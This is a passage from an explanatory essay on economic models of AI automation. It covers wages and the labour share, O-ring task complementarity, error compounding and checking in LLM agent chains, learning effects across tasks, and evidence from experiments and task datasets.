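Wages therefore stop growing with output, and the labour share tends to zero. The labour share can be no larger than the share of all computing capacity, in brains and computers together, that brains provide. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second for a brain and $10^{21}$ for all computers, so eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the machines. If machine capacity doubled every year, it would match that of brains in 16 to 23 years, and the labour share could then be at most a half. This assumes that software needs about as much computation as a brain to do the same work, which could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction. A discussion of the paper on the podcast Empiricrafting concluded that work with social or physical constraints would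 probably keep the labour share above zero for centuries. That is compatible with Restrepo's result, which gives the limit of the labour share but not how long it takes to get there.

Restrepo also proves that total wages are at least as high after this transition as before it. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there. This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two compare the end point with different starting points. Restrepo's workers start without any computers, so they need no capital to recreate their old economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage without machines is $A$, the same as after full automation. Their collapse starts from an economy in which machines already do most tasks and the wage is 2.8 times $A$. To keep producing as they do today, workers would have to rent machines,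 and in that calibration the return on capital roughly triples. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources.

Whether wages fall suddenly depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is the constraint, firms automate a worker's last task only when the machine costs as much as her wage, so her pay doesn't drop. If firms have plenty of computing power but lack the algorithm, her pay may be far above the machine's cost when the algorithm arrives, in which case her pay falls at once. The cliff in the wage ceiling is an extreme example of the second case.

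Wages could still grow after full automation if computers also did research. In Restrepo's version with science, better technology makes both labour and computing more productive. His output formula implies, for example, that if computing grows by 30 per cent a year and technology by 10, wages grow by 10 per cent and output by 40. The labour share still goes to zero because output grows faster than wages.

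### Why the last tasks may go slowly

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) treat data as the constraint. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to $D^{\eta}$, where $D$ is the amount of data about that task and η is between 0 and 1, so each extra batch of data helps less. Work produces data as a by-product, whoever does it. When a bookkeeper chases a late payer, she also adds to the record from which a machine could learn to chase late payers.

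If tasks are complements and the amount of capital is fixed, machines eventually take over almost everything, but the share left to people shrinks only as a power of time:

$$1-\Phi\;\propto\;t^{-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}}$$

With η at 0.2, the value they use in their illustrations, the exponent is −1/4, so each halving of the remaining share of tasks takes 16 times as long as the one before. If machines instead took over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, every halving would take about 69 years. In their simulation, automation is fast at first and slows noticeably once machines do about 95 per cent of tasks.

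In this case, wages level off even if automation is slow. Machines can do the remaining tasks, but too inefficiently to be worth using. As data accumulates, capital becomes more productive at the tasks it already does, so its rental price rises. Its productivity at the next task to be automated also rises, and in the long run it does so in proportion to the rental price. The cost of using a machine for that task therefore levels off, and so does the wage, since firms won't pay a person more than the machine would cost.

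In this model, workers are worse off in the long run when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, although this complementarity usually protects them. It pushes the economy to do more of the tasks that machines are bad at, which generates the data that makes machines better at them. Automation can remain incomplete and wages can grow forever only when σ exceeds $1/\eta$ (5 in the paper's illustrations). Even then, machines end up doing nearly everything if data from one task helps with others and those links connect the whole economy.

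The power law is less robust than the wage result. If people can also build more capital, output becomes infinite in finite time, while wages still level off. The link between data and productivity is also partly a guess. Experiments with language models show that errors fall predictably with more data, but Farboodi and colleagues call it a "substantial" assumption that this translates directly into economic productivity.

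### Why the models disagree

| Model | Tasks left to people in the long run | Long-run wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | shrink by a constant fraction a year | grows steadily | constant |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | none that only people can do | $A$ | falls to zero |
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks never automated | 3% | grows only as fast as people improve, about 0.5% a year | rises to 100% |
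| Restrepo | supplementary work at most | levels off at or below the cost of replacement | falls to zero |
| Farboodi and colleagues, complements | shrink ever more slowly | levels off | falls to zero |

Most of these differences come from whether a machine could do the last tasks at some price. For Aghion and colleagues it can't, so only the supply of other people limits what people can charge. For Restrepo and for Farboodi and colleagues it can, so the machine's cost limits the wage even while people still do the work. Knowing what a machine would cost for the tasks firms have chosen not to automate would help distinguish these cases, whereas counting the tasks people still do would not.

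When tasks are complements, σ mostly affects how fast wages grow as automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business has automated about 1.7 per cent of its remaining tasks a year since 1950. By the formula for the wage ceiling, that pace would raise wages by 2.4 per cent a year if σ is 0.3 and by 3.4 per cent if it is 0.5. Capital matters more than σ for where wages end up. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed resource is enough to turn endless wage growth into a fall, even with the same tail and σ.

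We can learn little from past growth about what happens when only a few tasks are left. Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the pattern of private business. Under that assumption, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero if 3 per cent of tasks always need people, stays at around 36 per cent if the share of tasks that need people approaches zero but never reaches it, and rises to 100 per cent if machines can one day do every task. Economic growth follows indistinguishable paths in all three cases for the first 75 years.

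## What changes when one weak step spoils the whole product?

In the models so far, people and machines can do more or less of a task, but they can't do it badly. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modeled work that can be done badly, where a mistake at one step can ruin the product even if every other step was done excellently. He named the model after the O-ring seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

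### Qualities that multiply

In Kremer's model, a product needs $n$ tasks. The quality of the worker at task $i$, written $q_i$, is the share of its full value that the product keeps, on average, once that worker has done the task. A quality of 0.95 might mean a 5 per cent chance of making the product worthless, or a certain loss of 5 per cent of its value. Expected output is

$$E(y)=k^{\alpha}\,(q_1q_2\cdots q_n)\,nB$$

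where $k$ is capital and $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes.

Tasks in a CES function with σ below one are complements too, but more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Suppose a product takes 100 equally important tasks, and workers halve their input to one of them. With σ at 0.5, output falls by 1 per cent. If they halve the quality of one task in Kremer's function, output falls by 50 per cent. Extra staff can't make up for the lost quality, because Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. That isn't true of all work, and Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker.

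In Kremer's model, a careful worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are also careful, so people of similar skill end up working together and pay rises steeply with skill. Leaving capital aside, if each member of one ten-person team is 10 per cent worse than the members of another, the weaker team produces and earns 65 per cent less. If everyone's quality at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, is halved, output falls by 75 per cent, and so does the reward for getting better at any other task. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), Autor applied the same reasoning to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

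### How errors build up

If all $N$ steps must succeed and each fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of success is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. At 99 per cent reliability per step, all 100 steps succeed about 37 per cent of the time, and the chance drops below one half at the 69th step. At 99.9 per cent per step, all 100 steps succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

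These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how big a step is. Kremer points out that a waiter's work can count as one task with a quality of 0.97, or as three tasks (ordering, serving and payment) with a quality of about 0.99 each. Similarly, 1,000 steps at 99.9 per cent are no riskier than 100 steps at 99 per cent. Dividing work more finely therefore doesn't make it more fragile, as long as the error rate per step falls in proportion. But one botched task can still ruin the whole product, however small the task is, whereas on the continuum leaving a single task undone has no effect on output.

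### Checks and backups

The formula assumes that nobody catches a mistake. Kremer gives the exception of a second pilot who takes over if the first fails. If each pilot is 90 per cent reliable and they fail independently, the pair is 99 per cent reliable. This reverses the complementarity, because a good second pilot adds less when the first is better.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used backups at every step. They had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves. For each move, they sampled answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

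$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each answer is correct with probability $p = 0.99$, accepting an answer only once it leads by two votes raises the reliability of each step to 99.99 per cent and takes about two answers per step. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds 99 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when each step uses a single answer. A lead of four votes gives about the same success rate over a million steps.

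Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and the mistakes are largely independent. If every copy of a model gets the same one step in a thousand wrong, voting cannot raise the success rate over 100 steps above about 90 per cent. Votes are also easier to count when the answers are puzzle moves than when they are differently worded letters to a tax office.

Someone also has to act on an error after noticing it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their errors in time. The best model tested in *AgentProcessBench* (2026) correctly located the first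 error in 66 per cent of cases. A checker that caught two-thirds of errors and always corrected them successfully would raise the success rate over 100 steps from 37 to about 72 per cent.

People can also do the checking. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), AI carries out a chain of steps and a person checks only the final output. A longer chain needs no more checks, but it is less likely to succeed. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always reveals a failure, a failed chain starts again, and the AI's running time is ignored. With 100 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, checking only at the end takes an average of 27 minutes, including repeats. At 90 per cent, it is best to check about every ten steps, which takes nearly five hours in total. A tenfold fall in the error rate cuts the checking time by about the same factor. *When Should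 Users Check?* (2025) also counts the time needed to find where an error began, which is a reason to check more often.

### One worker, four tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's function to a single worker who does every task in a job. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the worker has $h$ hours, and if she spends $h_s$ hours on task $s$, its quality is $a\,h_s$, where $a$ is her productivity. If a machine does a task instead, at a fixed quality θ and a rental cost $r$, the worker spreads the hours she saves over her remaining tasks.

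Suppose a worker's job has four tasks, and output is the product of their qualities. Let the quality of each task she does equal the share of her time she spends on it, let $q$ be the machine's quality, and ignore the rental cost for now. Working by hand, she gives each task a quarter of her time, so output is $(1/4)^4=1/256$. If a machine takes one task, she gives each of the others a third of her time, and output is $q\times(1/3)^3=q/27$. This is higher than before if $q$ is above 27/256, or about 0.105. Her own quality at that task was 0.25, so the machine raises output if it is more than about 42 per cent as good as she was.

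| Machines | Quality of each human task | Output | Better than no machines if $q$ exceeds | Better than one fewer machine if $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/256 | | |
| 1 | 1/3 | $q/27$ | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 1/2 | $q^2/4$ | 0.125 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 1 | $q^3$ | 0.157 | 0.25 |
| 4 | none | $q^4$ | 0.25 | 1 |

With $n$ tasks and $k$ machines, the condition for output to rise in Gans and Goldfarb's model is

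$$\theta>\frac{ah}{n}\left(1-\frac kn\right)^{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

The fraction $ah/n$ is the quality the worker achieved before she had any machines. The other factor is the discount from her being able to concentrate, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

The discount is this large because, in the model, doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the first machine would have to be 65 per cent as good as the worker instead of 42 per cent. If extra time didn't help at all, the machine would have to be as good as the worker. There is some evidence that people put more effort into the tasks they keep. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, Gong and Png (2022) ran a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and collect payment, and found that automating one task raised their effort at the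 other. But the model multiplies the quality of tasks, and a cashier who scans faster does not necessarily make fewer mistakes.

Gans and Goldfarb contrast their tasks with "separable" ones, though theirs are still separable in the sense that time spent on one doesn't change what an hour achieves at another. Their bigger departure from the standard model is dropping constant returns to the worker's time, so doubling her hours in the four-task job multiplies output by 16. They still assume that she can divide her time in any proportion without loss, and they leave out any losses from handing work over and anything she learns from one step that helps with the next.

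### Why machines may arrive several at a time

Now add the rental cost. Suppose a flawless product sells for £25,600, so that the worker alone brings in £100 on average. A machine has a quality of 0.5 and costs £800 to rent:

| Machines | Average sales | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100 |
| 1 | £474 | −£326 |
| 2 | £1,600 | £0 |
| 3 | £3,200 | £800 |
| 4 | £1,600 | −£1,600 |

A manager who tried one machine would conclude that automation isn't profitable, and the firm would still do worse with two machines than with none. But with three, it makes eight times as much as before. Automating one task makes automating the next more worthwhile, because each machine multiplies a larger output. If machines improve gradually, the best number for the firm jumps from none to three when their quality passes about 0.46. Demirer and colleagues find similar jumps in the length of AI chains.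 The jump depends on the rent. If machines were free, the firm would add them one at a time, as their quality reached each value in the last column of the earlier table.

The £800 left after rent is also the most the firm could pay the worker, so her income could rise eightfold even though machines do three-quarters of her tasks. Her share of sales would still fall from 100 per cent to at most 25. Because income and share can move in opposite directions, a result about one doesn't establish what happens to the other. This distinction matters for Tyler Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution, which cites the paper as a further reason to doubt that labour's share of income will collapse.

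Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* objects to Autor's argument because a higher average product doesn't guarantee a higher marginal product, which determines pay. The same objection could apply here. In the example, one more worker could run three more machines and add another £800, so marginal product equals average product. But the objection holds if customers are too scarce for the firm to sell the extra output at the same price.

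### When machines are better at every step

A machine can beat a worker who is juggling four tasks and still be worse than the same worker doing only one. In the example, the machine matches the juggling worker at a quality of 0.25 and the focused worker at 1. Between those levels, output is highest when she keeps one task. What she can earn from it depends on how well the firm could manage without her:

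| Machine quality | Left after rent with the worker and three machines | Left after rent with four machines | Most the firm would pay her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £800 | −£1,600 | £800 |
| 0.6 | £3,130 | £118 | £3,012 |
| 0.75 | £8,400 | £4,900 | £3,500 |
| 0.9 | £16,262 | £13,596 | £2,666 |
| 1 | £23,200 | £22,400 | £800 |

Her maximum pay rises and then falls, much like the wage in the economy-wide model, although she does the same task perfectly in every row. Better machines make her last task more valuable at first, but later they mostly make her easier to replace. At a machine quality of 1, her maximum pay equals the rent of the machine that could do her task. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, θ can also exceed $ah$, the quality she reaches when she spends all her time on one task. Replacing her would then improve the product, so the firm would keep her only if she cost less than the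 machine. The table also holds the product's price fixed. If four machines alone can make a profit, new firms should enter and push the price down, which would lower her maximum pay in the middle rows.

The last column shows the most a firm could pay her. Her actual pay depends on bargaining or on competition between employers. If her best alternative pays £100, a firm whose machines have a quality of 0.75 could pay her anything between £100 and £3,500. Kremer notes that dividing a team's output also involves complex bargaining when its members differ in skill.

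If the firm couldn't automate her last task, she could in principle demand all of the £8,400. But Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, find that the threat of automation can hold down wages even if firms never carry it out. Winning a large share may also be risky for her. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) show that when workers earn more than they could elsewhere, the premium distorts firms' decisions about automation. Firms have more reason to replace an expensive worker, even if replacing her saves society little. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that slow wage growth comes from policies that weakened workers' bargaining power and has little to do with technology. In the example both matter, since technology limits how much she could get and her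 bargaining power determines how much of that she does get.

### Do exposure scores overstate job losses?

Gans and Goldfarb claim that exposure indices that add up the risks to individual tasks will overstate displacement when tasks are complements. If machines can do three of a job's four tasks, such an index puts the job's exposure at 75 per cent, but the job still needs a person. The overstatement can be large for jobs with many tasks. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job disappears only when machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do a random 90 per cent of core tasks, they can take over 81 per cent of jobs with two core tasks but only 12 per cent of those with twenty, while an index that adds up task risks would give 90 per cent for both.

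Radiology is the usual example. Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training as radiologists. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, more than 500 AI imaging products are now cleared for use in the United States, yet radiologists are in greater demand than before. An ageing population is part of the reason, so complementary tasks can't explain all of the increase in demand.

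The claim is too strong as a general rule, because a job that still needs a person may need far fewer people. In the four-task example, three machines with a quality of 0.5 raise the number of good products per worker from 1 in 256 attempts to 1 in 8. If customers want no more of the product than before, 31 of every 32 workers (97 per cent) lose their jobs, so an index of 75 per cent understates the loss. All of them keep their jobs only if customers buy 32 times as much. Imas therefore treats how much demand responds to price as one of two things that decide whether exposure hurts workers.

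The other is how many tasks a job has. Imas worries more about lorry drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. A consultant who no longer has to make slides can spend more time with clients, whereas driving is most of a long-haul driver's job. Firms also have more reason to pay to automate a job's last remaining task than one of twenty, because they save a whole salary only when no tasks are left. One reader of the essay concluded that workers in O-ring jobs will become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". In the example, the fall is sudden only if pay can't adjust. If it can, the worker's pay declines gradually as the fourth machine improves, and she leaves when she can earn more elsewhere.

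These calculations all keep the list of tasks in each job fixed, but firms can regroup tasks once machines take some of them. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that ignoring this regrouping can make estimates too high or too low. Gans concludes that researchers have to measure how firms redraw jobs after adopting AI, because they can't tell the direction of the error from exposure alone.

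## What changes when it is costly to separate one step from the next?

In the standard model, a firm can give any task to a machine without affecting the work that people keep. This assumption, called separability, fails if people get better at one task by doing another. Splitting up tasks also adds work if someone has to explain or check the work whenever it changes hands. Either way, a firm can save very little by automating part of a job, then save a lot by automating the rest.

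### Learning one task by doing another

Employers usually hire people for whole jobs instead of buying each task separately. Philip Trammell suggests in *Workflows and Automation* (2026) that this may be because doing a task makes a worker more productive at related ones. He uses the term "workflow" for a cluster of tasks with strong learning effects of this kind.

A note reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* gives an example. A programmer spends half her time writing code and half debugging it. Then a language model takes over the writing. She saves half her time if she can debug the model's code as fast as her own, but nothing if debugging code she didn't write takes her twice as long. More generally, if she debugs at a fraction $s$ of her old speed, the model multiplies her output by $2s$. When $s$ is 0.8, she produces 60 per cent more. When $s$ is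 below 0.5, she is better off writing the code herself, even if the model is free.

To extend the example, suppose a workflow has four tasks, each of which takes an hour when the same person does them all. If she does only $m$ of them, her speed at each falls to $(m/4)^\gamma$ of what it was, where γ measures the strength of the learning effects. The work then takes her $m(4/m)^\gamma$ hours, or four hours if she ignores the machines:

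| Tasks machines can do | Hours, no learning effects (γ = 0) | Hours, γ = 0.5 | Hours, γ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ at 0.5, the first machine saves about half an hour and the fourth saves two hours. With stronger learning effects, machines save no time until they can do the whole workflow. Economists call such growing gains convex. Trammell's explanation is that workers keep doing some tasks that machines could do because the practice keeps them productive at the rest. They no longer need that practice once machines can do the rest too.

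Learning effects would also lower wages in the example economy. With ten units of capital per worker and half the tasks automated, the wage was 3.31. If workers became half as productive at the human tasks after they stopped doing the automated ones, the wage would be only about 1.8. Output would still be nearly double its level without automation because machines would produce so much in the automated tasks, but none of the increase would come from workers' freed time.

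Machines may also learn across tasks, and over a wider range than any one person can cover. Trammell argues that automating two jobs would then have more than twice the effect of automating one. Farboodi and colleagues model machines that learn from data, including data from other tasks. They find that markets generally don't direct this learning efficiently, presumably because a firm that generates useful data doesn't receive all the benefit.

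Tyler Cowen, who posted Trammell's note, expects the take-off in growth to be much slower than the power of AI models might suggest, "and then all at once", and asks when that would be. We can't tell from the argument without knowing which tasks the learning effects connect and how strong those effects are.

Splitting up a job can help rather than hurt when its tasks interfere with each other. In the supermarket that Gong and Png studied, cashiers who scanned faster took longer to collect payment. When cashiers only had to scan, they were over 10 per cent more productive at it, and learning didn't explain the improvement. If scanning took half their time, $s$ would be about 1.1, so a machine that collected the payments would raise output by 120 per cent instead of 100.

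### What programmers learned with an AI assistant

Trammell saw support for his idea in an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct answer if they asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, summarised the main results:

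| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |

A quiz gap this large would be unlikely if AI made no difference (p = 0.01), but the difference in time could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The paper gives the quiz gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, slightly less than in the table.

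The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. That fits Trammell's example well, since people who wrote more of the code themselves became better at finding errors in code.

The experiment is weaker evidence that slow debugging of unfamiliar code is the reason AI saves no time. Shen and Tamkin attribute the small time saving to some participants spending up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because many people without AI struggled with basic Python syntax. In the main study, everyone got syntax hints, and most of the time advantage disappeared.

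How people used the assistant also seems to matter. The four who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven others asked only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have been better programmers to begin with. But if the pattern is real, much of the learning comes from working out what the code does. A worker could then let the assistant write the code and keep most of the skill, though she would use some of the time she saved to study what it wrote.

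The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the loss of skill lasts. The loss could matter more over a career, because people often move from doing tasks to managing others who do them. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models this by letting how much workers learn on the job, the share of tasks that firms automate and the move from worker to manager depend on one another.

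### Three ways to do a step

Even without learning effects, a firm may save little by automating one task if somebody has to check the result before the next task can begin. Demirer and colleagues model work as a sequence of steps, all of which are needed for each unit of output. They use "step" for what other models call a task, and "task" for any stretch of steps that a person handles as one piece of work.

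Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. The firm can have each step done in one of three ways:

| Way of doing a step | What happens | Human time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | a person does it without AI | $t^M$ |
| Augmented | AI does it and a person checks the output | $t^A/q$ on average |
| Automated | AI does it and passes the output straight to the next AI step | none |

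Here $t^A$ is the time needed to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and $q$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the worker tries again, so a success rate of one half doubles the average time. The model leaves out the cost of running the AI.

A step can be automated only as part of a chain, a run of neighbouring AI steps with a person checking the last one. The data scientist might ask for a finished report and check only that, leaving the AI to fetch the data and build the analysis unseen. A chain takes

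$$\frac{t^A_{\text{last}}}{q_1q_2\cdots q_n}$$

of human time on average. The success rates multiply, as in the O-ring model.

In Demirer and colleagues' short run, jobs and wages are fixed, and the firm chooses the mix of manual steps and chains that takes the least time. It can't decide about each step separately, because the time it takes to give a step to AI depends on how the neighboring steps are done.

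### The same four steps in two orders

Suppose a piece of work has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. A person takes 8 minutes to do an easy step, or 6 minutes to check an AI attempt, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes to do, or 3.5 minutes to check, and the AI succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

If the steps alternate between easy and hard, the firm does best to use no AI. Augmenting an easy step takes 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes on average, slightly more than doing it by hand, and augmenting a hard one takes 11.7 minutes instead of 6. A chain of an easy step followed by a hard one takes 3.5/(0.7 × 0.3) = 16.7 minutes, compared with 14 by hand. The work therefore takes 28 minutes, the same as before AI.

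If the two easy steps come first, the firm can chain them. The chain takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the whole piece of work takes 24.2 minutes. AI now does half the steps, although it is no better at any of them. An exposure score would be the same for both orders.

In an early version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues describe a lecturer who does background reading, drafts slides and thinks up examples in one block of preparation. AI could do these steps as a chain. A tutor does similar things in between questions from a student, so AI could chain few of them.

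Chains can also include steps that people do better. Take these three:

| Step | By hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 95% |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30% |
| 3 | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 90% |

When each step is assigned separately, the first two are faster by hand, and the work takes 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three as a chain takes 15.6 minutes. AI rarely gets step 2 right, and the chain needs about four attempts, but each attempt takes only the 4 minutes needed to check step 3. The main time saving is on step 1, which AI does reliably but which takes a long time to check on its own. In most task models, by contrast, each task goes to whoever can do it more cheaply.

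This result assumes that checking the last step reveals every earlier mistake and takes no longer when the chain is longer. Neither assumption is safe for a report based on the wrong data, because it may look just like one based on the right data. If checking the finished work took more than about 9 minutes instead of 4, the three-step chain would take longer than the arrangement without chains. Demirer and colleagues note that a moderate increase in checking time for each added step wouldn't change the logic.

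Learning effects could also make checking slower. In the four-step example, a check takes 6 minutes, and the chain stops being worthwhile if it takes more than 7.8. A worker who has lost practice at the automated steps might well need that much longer to find a mistake, especially as debugging suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

### Better AI may save little until chains form

Chains also produce convex gains, but for a different reason from Trammell's workflows, where the gains grow as machines become able to do more tasks. With chains, the gains can grow as AI becomes more reliable at the same tasks, because greater reliability eventually makes a longer chain worthwhile.

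Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a hard step followed by an easy one, which take a person 6 and 8 minutes. The hard step is as difficult for AI as eleven easy steps in a row, and checking the easy step takes 4 minutes. The average time then falls as follows:

| AI success on the easy step | AI success on the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 0% | both by hand | 14 |
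| 70% | 2% | AI does the easy step | 11.7 |
| 90% | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 95% | 57% | AI does both in a chain | 7.4 |
| 100% | 100% | AI does both in a chain | 4 |

Raising reliability on the easy step from 50 to 90 per cent saves 3.6 minutes, and the last ten points save 6.4. Some of this difference comes from how the table measures progress, since the hard step improves most over the same ten points. But the saving per point also jumps at about 92 per cent, where the chain starts to take less time than the alternative. Another percentage point of reliability saves about 0.05 minutes just below that level and about 1.3 minutes just above it.

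Someone who judged AI by its savings so far would therefore underestimate the next improvement. But the gains diminish within each arrangement, so we should expect returns to slow for a time whether or not another threshold lies ahead.

### Redrawing jobs in the long run

In the long run, firms can also change which steps belong to which job. Demirer and colleagues assume that a job's hourly wage is proportional to all the skills it requires, even though the worker uses only some of them at any moment. The wage bill for a job is then its total skill multiplied by its total time. This favours narrow jobs, because firms pay for less unused skill. But each time work passes from one worker to the next, someone has to spend time explaining it. For example, a professor wipes the board during a lecture because finding someone lower-paid to do it would cost more.

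Consider three tasks with the following requirements:

| Task | Skill | Time | Extra time if another worker takes over afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | none |

Three separate jobs cost (3 × 4) + (1 × 2.5) + (2 × 2) = 18.5. Putting the first two tasks into one job costs (4 × 3.5) + 4 = 18, because it avoids the slow hand-over after task 1. Putting all three tasks into one job costs 6 × 5 = 30. The firm therefore combines tasks 1 and 2.

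AI can make this firm's jobs narrower or broader. If it reduces the skill needed for task 1 from 3 to 1, the hand-over takes place at a lower wage, and three separate jobs become cheapest, at 10.5. If it reduces both the skill and the time needed for task 3 to 0.2, one job covering all the tasks is cheapest, at 13.4. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

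They also assume that the skills for different steps don't overlap, which is nearly the opposite of Trammell's assumption. In their model, firms accept the burden of broad jobs to avoid hand-overs, whereas in his, a broad job makes the worker better at each part. We could tell the two explanations apart if AI made hand-overs easy, for instance by writing good summaries of unfinished work. Jobs that exist to avoid hand-overs should then split up, while jobs held together by learning should not.

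### Do AI steps occur side by side?

To test the short-run model, Demirer and colleagues used the 2023 exposure scores for O*NET tasks to identify which steps AI could do, and Anthropic's records of conversations with its chatbot Claude to identify which steps it actually does. They also needed the order of the steps, which O*NET doesn't give, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks into the most reasonable sequence.

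They also used the Process Classification Framework (PCF), a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners recorded 13,482 steps in the order they perform them. Its information about AI is poorer than O*NET's, because each step had to take its labels from the most similar O*NET task. As a result, AI appears to do only 4 per cent of PCF steps, compared with 13 per cent of O*NET tasks.

| Prediction | Result in O*NET | Result in the PCF |
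|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | average run of 1.45 steps | average run of 1.16 steps |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the one next to it | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely, with controls | too few comparable steps to test |
| AI does less where the steps it could do are scattered | no clear effect | clear effect |

To test the first prediction, they shuffled the order of the steps 1,000 times, and in another 1,000 trials they moved steps at random between similar occupations or processes. The real runs were longer than the shuffled ones in both datasets, although an average length of 1.45 steps means that most runs are a single step.

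The second test compares similar tasks in different occupations. Without controls for the type of occupation or work, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. Comparing only tasks of the same detailed type reduced this to 5 points for the task before and 4 for the one after. With these controls, tasks two places away made no clear difference, as one would expect if chains are short.

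For the third, they counted how many separate pieces of work people would have if every run of exposed steps became one chain, and divided this by the number of steps. In the four-step example, the result is 1 when easy and hard steps alternate and 0.75 when the easy ones are together. In the PCF, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps AI does, holding the share of exposed steps constant. In O*NET, the fall was between 0.01 and 0.09, and none of the estimates was statistically different from zero. The February 2026 version of the paper had reported a substantial effect in O*NET, so this part of the evidence is now weaker. The October version suggests that the effect is hard to detect when a language model has to guess the order.

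All three results are correlations, and none directly shows a chain. Claude's records combine conversations from many people, and the tests count a step as an AI step whether or not anyone checked the output. Three AI steps in a row could therefore come from three different users, each checking one answer. Learning effects might also lead workers to give related tasks to AI together, and Bick and colleagues' survey suggested that people who use AI for some tasks start using it for others. The tests are therefore better evidence that neighbouring steps matter than that chaining is the reason.

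### What remains when firms are added up

Economists who use the standard model could reply that the order of steps is a matter for individual firms, and that an economy-wide function can leave it out. Demirer and colleagues supply a version of this reply themselves. Under certain assumptions, their firms add up to

$$Y=\left[\theta_V V^{\rho}+\theta_M M^{\rho}+(1-\theta_V-\theta_M)K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

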